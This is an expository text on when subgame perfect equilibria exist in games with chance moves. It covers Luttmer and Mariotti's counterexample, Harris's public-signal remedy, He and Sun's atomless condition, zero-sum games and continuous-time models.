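Player 4 prefers u if x is negative and d if x is positive. When x is 0, player 4 is indifferent, and player 3 wants to play U only if player 4 will then play u with probability at least 1/2.

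So play is U and u after a negative x, and D after a positive x. If a₁ + a₂ is below 2, each case has probability 1/2, and players 1 and 2 have expected payoffs of 3/2 · a₁ and 3/2 · a₂, so both want to choose a number as close to 1 as they can. But if both choose exactly 1, x is certain to be 0, and their payoffs depend on how players 3 and 4 behave when indifferent.

For players 1 and 2 both to choose 1, each would have to get 3/2. That requires (U, u) half the time and D the other half, so player 4 would have to choose u whenever player 3 chose U. But if player 3 expects u, player 3 strictly prefers U and won't randomise. So whatever players 3 and 4 do, at least one of players 1 and 2 gets 1 or less. If it is player 2, player 2 has no best reply to a₁ = 1. If it is player 1, choosing slightly less than 1 gives almost 3/2, and no choice is best. Randomising doesn't help, because any number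 below 1 is worse than a slightly larger one.

In the licence game, the official could produce the missing lottery alone, but here two players would have to randomise together, and they have no way of doing so.

### A signal that everyone sees

Suppose players 3 and 4 both see a coin toss before they move. After heads, they can play (U, u). After tails, player 3 can play D because player 4 would answer U with d. Neither gains by deviating when x is 0. Players 1 and 2 then get 3/2 each by choosing 1, and the game has an equilibrium.

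Harris had arrived at this remedy through a game with simultaneous moves. Two punters each pay for part of an injection given to two greyhounds, the greyhounds choose how fast to run, and two referees each name a winner. A punter gets 1 if both referees name their dog and −1 otherwise, less what they paid. After any injection, the greyhounds randomise their times and never tie. Both referees therefore name the same dog, and each dog wins half the time. With no injection, the dogs finish together and the referees have to choose independently. If they name the first dog with probabilities p and q, the punters get

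2pq − 1 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − 1,

which can't both be 0 or more. One punter would therefore rather pay for a tiny injection and get almost 0. The race had served the referees as a public signal, and the signal disappears when the injection does.

Harris and colleagues prove that a large class of games with continuous payoffs has a subgame perfect equilibrium if everyone sees a random signal before each stage. The players can use the signal to achieve any average of the equilibrium payoffs available after a given history. If equilibrium play after nearby histories approaches a lottery as those histories converge to the given one, the players can carry out that lottery at the given history.

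The objection to adding a public signal is that it is not part of the game the modeller wrote down. Harris answers that players already have to coordinate on one of several equilibria, and a signal only lets them coordinate on a random one. Any limit of equilibria of finer and finer finite versions of a game is also an equilibrium of the game with signals, which supports including them. But signals can also change the analysis of a game, and Gul and Pearce used the same kind of public signal to undermine forward induction.

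### Draws without lumps

He and Sun show that chance moves within the game can often provide the signal. For example, Luttmer and Mariotti's game can be changed so that x is spread over a range wider by a small ε at each end, and players 3 and 4 treat every x between −ε and ε as a tie. If players 1 and 2 both choose 1, x still varies between −ε and ε. Players 3 and 4 can then play (U, u) when x is negative and D otherwise, just as they would after a coin toss, and players 1 and 2 get 3/2 each.

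The general condition is that no single result of the chance move has positive probability, a property He and Sun call atomless. Suppose the equilibria that could follow each result x give several payoffs with gaps between them. When we average over x, we can pick one payoff for some values of x and another for the rest, in any proportion. The averages therefore have no gaps, even if players use only pure strategies, and they can't jump as earlier actions change.

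With this condition, a game with perfect information and continuous payoffs has a pure subgame perfect equilibrium. If players also move simultaneously, a subgame perfect equilibrium exists in mixed strategies. Luttmer and Mariotti's game violates the condition only at a₁ = a₂ = 1, where x is certain to be 0, but this is enough for the result to fail.

A pure equilibrium also still exists if chance always draws from the same finite set of results. Suppose the entrant can choose any shop size s between 0 and 1, and demand is High with probability 0.4 + 0.2s and Low otherwise. The size changes the probabilities but not the possible results, so the theorem applies. In the licence game, by contrast, the range of possible findings shrinks to a point as the firms spend less.

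He and Sun also cover payoffs that are discontinuous in the outcome of a chance move, if the probabilities in each stage have a density with respect to one fixed atomless distribution. In an earlier version of the article, *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015), they apply this to firms that see a new demand shock each period and then choose their outputs, with prices that also depend on past output.

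### Two players with opposed interests

A two-player zero-sum game with perfect information and continuous payoffs has a pure subgame perfect equilibrium even if individual chance outcomes have positive probability. This is because a player's choice between two equally good actions doesn't change the opponent's expected payoff, which is the negative of the player's own.

In a game with finitely many stages, we can check this by backward induction. The payoffs at the end are continuous. They stay continuous when we average over a chance move whose probabilities vary continuously with earlier play, and when a player takes the best action from a closed and bounded set that also varies continuously with earlier play. Every player who moves therefore maximises a continuous function, so a best action exists. The argument fails for the licence game because the official's choice when indifferent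 determines which firm gets 2.

### Chance in continuous time

The games above are still played in stages. In many models in economics and finance, players can act at any moment while a price or demand fluctuates continuously.

In continuous time, a plan may lead to no outcome. For example, a player may plan to press a button at every moment after time 0 unless they have already pressed it. If they first press it at time t, they have broken the plan by not pressing it at t/2. If they never press it, they break the plan at every moment after time 0.

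Game theorists usually treat chance as a player called nature, but the most general theory of game trees handles continuous time only for paths that stay constant for a while between changes. This excludes Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random fluctuation. Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, replaces nature's moves with a single lottery at the start, which selects one tree from a forest. Nobody sees the result at first, and each player gradually learns more about which tree was selected, for example by watching a price. The lottery is similar to Bohnenblust's umpire, who drew one plan for chance before the game began. One can then check separately for each tree whether a strategy profile leads to exactly one outcome.
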